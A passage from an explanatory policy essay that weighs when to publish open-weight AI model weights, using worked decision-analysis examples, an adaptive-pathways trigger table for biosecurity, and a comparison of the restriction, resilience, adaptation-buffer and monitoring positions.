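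A developer can get some of this evidence by giving the weights to vetted outsiders first. If their work raised the accuracy to 75 per cent, waiting would be worth 23, and it would still be slightly better than publishing even if the outside tests reduced that value by another 10. But Arrow, Fisher and Henry analysed all-or-nothing decisions, and sharing the weights with a few outsiders is a partial release. Economists have argued about whether the prospect of learning still favours caution when people choose *how much* to commit. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher conclude that it usually does, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

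Neither tests nor vetted access can resolve every doubt. The OECD chapter notes that delay has no benefit if the uncertainty is permanent. Waiting a month may show whether a model can build browser exploits, but not how much it raises the yearly chance of an epidemic. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a developer can name the question it will answer by waiting.

Other developers may also publish even if one holds back. Suppose a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, so that four fifths of both the good and the harm will happen anyway. If waiting still subtracts 10, waiting for a perfect test is worth 2, which is less than the 2.4 from publishing now. Hedlin also worries that the United States will cede the global ecosystem of open models to China unless it makes safer ones of its own.

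Governments can sometimes change what rivals do. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Webster also points out that a Chinese regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on development and security, and that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. A shared limit on the most dangerous models is therefore possible, though a developer that waits alone can't count on one.

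### When nobody agrees on the odds

The example assumed that everyone accepts the 60 per cent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such numbers for AI policy at all. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has neither a useful record of similar events nor a precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

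Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. NTIA cited several methods for handling it, including robust decision making. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel et al., 2013) describes this method as using many computer experiments to create a large set of scenarios and testing possible actions against them. The aim is to find an action that works acceptably in most futures, even if it is rarely the best.

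A real analysis might use thousands of scenarios, but four are enough to show the idea. This table uses the earlier example, with a test that is right 80 per cent of the time:

| Scenario | Publish now | Test first | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of good, harm of 120 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| 90% chance of good, harm of 120 | 78 | 60 | 0 |
| 30% chance of good, harm of 120 | −54 | −3 | 0 |
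| 60% chance of good, harm of 600 | −180 | −10 | 0 |

Testing first is the best choice in only one row, but it is never more than about 18 units worse than the best choice. Publishing now can be 180 units worse, and never publishing can be 78 units worse. An optimist and a pessimist could both accept testing first without agreeing on which row is right.

Planners also look for scenarios in which the favoured action fails. If a bad outcome did 3,000 units of harm, testing before publishing would be worth −202, because the test lets through one bad model in five. The test would have to be right 96 per cent of the time to match never publishing. People who take catastrophe seriously therefore have good reason to reject this compromise, even if it looks robust to everybody else, unless the tests are much better.

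### Plans that change on a signal

Haasnoot and colleagues developed a second method that NTIA cites, adaptive pathways. Planners first define success, then estimate when each policy will stop achieving it. That moment is the policy's tipping point, and its expected date is the policy's sell-by date. Planners then draw the possible sequences of policies like a metro map, showing where they can switch from one policy to another. Finally, they choose what to monitor (signposts) and the values that should prompt a change (triggers).

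They tried it on the water system of the lower Rhine in the Netherlands. In their scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population is then between 12 and 24 million. They estimated that the current policy would probably work for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten more. The map also shows where one choice rules out another. For instance, if the government controls floods with huge pumps and keeps the country's main lake at its present level, it can't also store more fresh water by raising the lake.

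A similar plan for open weights and biology might begin by letting developers publish after short tests. Its goal would be to prevent a downloadable model from giving novices substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The triggers here are only illustrations:

| Signpost | Trigger | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Written laboratory tasks | A closed model helps novices much more than earlier models did | Start a laboratory trial and require companies to screen DNA orders |
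| Laboratory trial | Novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as those with only the internet | Hold back the weights of equally skilled models |
| Screening of DNA orders | Nearly all suppliers screen, and tests show that the checks work | Review the hold and consider lifting it |
| Open models from abroad | Somebody publishes equally skilled weights | Reconsider the hold and put more money into detecting and treating disease |

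The first response would be useful even after a false alarm, so it needs less evidence than the hold. The last two triggers could loosen the restriction, which makes the plan easier for supporters of openness to accept.

Laboratory trials like Active Site's take longer than new abilities take to reach open models, so the plan's second trigger would come too late unless a trial was already under way when the closed model appeared. The trial would also probably miss an effect of that size unless it was larger than Active Site's or used easier tasks.

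The method is easier to use for water planning than for open weights. Haasnoot and colleagues say that the estimated timing of a tipping point need only be roughly right, such as 50 years for one that could come in 40 or 60. For open weights, an error of a few months can be as long as the whole lag. Everyone can also read the same sea-level gauge, whereas AI developers have a commercial interest in how a dangerous ability is measured. There is little proof that the method works even for water, since Haasnoot and colleagues tested it on a simplified case. Its main advantage for open weights is that governments, developers and critics would have to argue about the thresholds before a particular company's product was at stake.

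### Restriction above a level of capability

The four main policy positions differ largely in which forecasts they rely on. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue for keeping some future models closed. They accept that openness has brought large net benefits so far and do not claim that the models of 2023 were already too risky.

They argue that a powerful model differs from ordinary software. When programmers publish code, other people can find its flaws and help fix them. A model's flaws are harder to fix, and a malicious user has good reason to keep the flawed version.

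Seger and colleagues think that developers can often provide the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as giving researchers supervised access. They doubt that open weights give the public much power over AI, because more people can build with the model but the public gains little say in the big companies' decisions. Citizens' assemblies or regulation by elected governments could do more.

They would keep a model closed, "at least initially", if its risks outweighed its benefits, and would reconsider as defences improve. Anthropic's Dario Amodei likewise calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

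The case for restricting a model's release depends on predicting what people could turn it into afterward. Seger and colleagues want testers to fine-tune each model before the release decision, but GLM-5.2's abrupt improvement in the summer of 2026 shows how much such tests could miss. The case also depends on what rivals publish. Seger and colleagues concede that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. If the tests work and the main developers comply, though, restriction can prevent irreversible harm.

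### Openness with resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding misuse, wherever it comes from. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and think that trying to keep it in a few hands would make the world more fragile. A system that relies on secrecy can fail because of a single leak or a cheaper training method. As training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep capable models from spreading.

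Some measures would be useful whatever happens with AI, such as early-warning systems and help for defenders who want to adopt new tools. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these programs, and they became core tools for defence. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

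They also argue that restrictions on AI can gain a few months at most, because open models are so close behind. But they accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time. They don't expect a smooth transition, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

This position depends mainly on conversion, since it assumes that defenders keep up and that the physical obstacles to making weapons remain. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit the case for resilience if organisations adopt the ordinary security practices that the UK cyber agency thinks would prevent nearly all of them. The position also depends on AI remaining controllable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, and they want governments to be ready to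 change course.

### Preparation during the lag

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), agrees that permanent restriction would fail, but criticises opponents of restriction who leave the danger unaddressed. She argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few organisations able to do it. But matching any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, so more organisations can do it. Similarly, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

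Toner therefore treats the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare for abilities that will soon be widespread. Governments could help the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also argue for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

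Preparation depends on forecasts of the lag and of particular dangers. Five months may be enough to fix a well-maintained browser, but not to develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner argues that the buffer should begin when a clear forecast appears, before any model has the ability. In 2025 she thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Acting on a forecast gives more time to prepare but risks wasting money if the forecast is wrong. Broad measures like disease monitoring are therefore better early investments than defences against one predicted attack.

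Toner doubts that adaptation will be enough if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years. New techniques could also suddenly improve models that people have already downloaded, which would leave no time to adapt. Her argument is about misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems escaping control.

### Monitoring with the option kept

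NTIA thought the evidence available in 2024 couldn't settle whether to restrict open-weight models, so it favoured letting releases continue while the government watched for danger. It also wanted to support openness in the meantime, for example by funding research into how open models could do more good.

This resembles the argument from option value, but a government that monitors keeps its choice only about future models. It gives up its choice about every model published in the meantime, whereas a developer that waits can still choose whether to release its own. Monitoring is reasonable if each release adds little risk and warning comes before a dangerous one.

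NTIA's position therefore depends on forecasting the lag and the next dangerous ability well enough to act in time. It also depends on other countries, because NTIA expected restrictions to work only if governments broadly agreed on them. In a comment that NTIA quotes, Johns Hopkins University proposed that the government prepare export controls for open models with dangerous biological abilities, without imposing them yet. Officials could settle the legal authority, the tests and the wording in advance, leaving only the decision to impose the controls for the months between the closed model and its open equivalent.
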